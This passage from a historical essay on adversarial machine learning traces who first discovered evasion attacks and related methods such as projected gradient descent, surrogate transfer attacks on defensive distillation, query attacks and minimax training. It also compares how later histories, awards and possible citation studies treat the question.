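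Biggio and Roli say that others independently rediscovered this kind of attack. But neither Biggio's group nor Mądry's invented the method behind it, projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues call "the standard method for large-scale constrained optimization". Both groups probably inherited it from optimisation. The later contribution was in how Mądry's group used it, and Biggio credits them with the first adversarial training that worked against many different attack algorithms.

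The field may have lost some time by repeating earlier work on surrogate models. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence called distillation, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities instead of from the original labels. This masks the gradient, so attacks that rely on it stall. A year later, Papernot and others defeated the defence by attacking a surrogate with a smoother decision function and transferring the resulting adversarial examples to the defended network. Biggio and Roli describe this as essentially the limited-knowledge attack of 2013. The PDF experiments had also shown that a flat gradient could make a neural network look more secure than it was, which was a good reason to distrust any defence that hid the gradient.

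It is hard to say whether the people who repeated this work missed the earlier papers or read them without seeing the connection. Papernot's 2017 paper appeared at the same conference series that published the classification of attacks by Barreno's group in 2006, so the older literature was not hard to find.

Query attacks are more likely to have been developed separately in watermarking and machine learning, because the two fields had different conferences and vocabularies. Quiring and colleagues, who compared the fields most closely, believe that researchers in each were unaware of the other's work. Within machine learning, though, Lowd and Meek's query attack was known, and Biggio and colleagues cite it.

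The history of minimax training that Mądry and colleagues give is accurate but narrow. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, the explicit formulation "in the context of adversarial examples" first appeared in three papers from 2015. Globerson and Roweis had published a minimax method for altered test inputs in 2006, at one of the main machine-learning conferences, and had tested it on spam and digits. Whether their work counts as an earlier instance depends on whether a digit with deleted pixels is an adversarial example. Biggio's 2013 paper cites their work on its second page, where it sorts earlier defences into minimax and game-theoretic approaches.

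### How later histories date the origin

The 2025 terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology traces early instances of evasion to Kearns and Li in 1988, and then to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005. The 1988 date is a mistake, because Kearns and Li's adversary corrupts the examples that an algorithm learns from, which the same guide would classify as poisoning. Network inversion is a better candidate for a precursor from the 1980s. The guide is more reliable on 2013, where it credits Szegedy's and Biggio's groups with discovering the gradient method separately.

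Other histories differ mainly in what they cover. Trusov and colleagues called their 2025 survey of image recognition *A decade of adversarial examples*, while Biggio spoke in the same year of twenty years of attacks and defences. Both counts are reasonable, since the first starts with the deep-network papers and the second with spam filters.

Both sides have received awards, but the awards recognise lasting influence, which a paper can have without being first. Szegedy's paper was runner-up for the ICLR Test of Time award in 2024. The International Conference on Machine Learning gave its 2022 Test of Time award to a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, but that paper is about poisoning support vector machines, so the award has little bearing on who first had the idea of an adversarial example. Biggio lists no award for the 2013 evasion paper. A conference chooses from papers it published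 itself, so no committee has had to compare the two discoveries.

### What could settle more

Nobody appears to have published a citation-network study that compares these fields. By mapping which papers cite which across thousands of reference lists, such a study could show when deep-network researchers began to cite the spam and malware papers regularly, and whether a few authors who knew both fields made the connection for everyone else. It could also find chains of citations too long to notice by reading, such as one from the watermarking attacks of the 1990s to the query attacks of 2017. But it would miss anything people learned from a talk, a colleague or a textbook, and it would count a reference added at a referee's request the same as one that gave the authors their idea.

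The authors' archives would be more useful for the two discoveries of 2013. Szegedy's code or image files from 2011 could confirm his recollection. Drafts and e-mails from Biggio's group could show when they first tried the gradient, and whether anyone had told them about the results then circulating privately among deep-learning researchers. Referees' reports on Szegedy's paper might show whether somebody pointed out the security literature before the final version, in which case leaving it out of the reference list would have been a choice.
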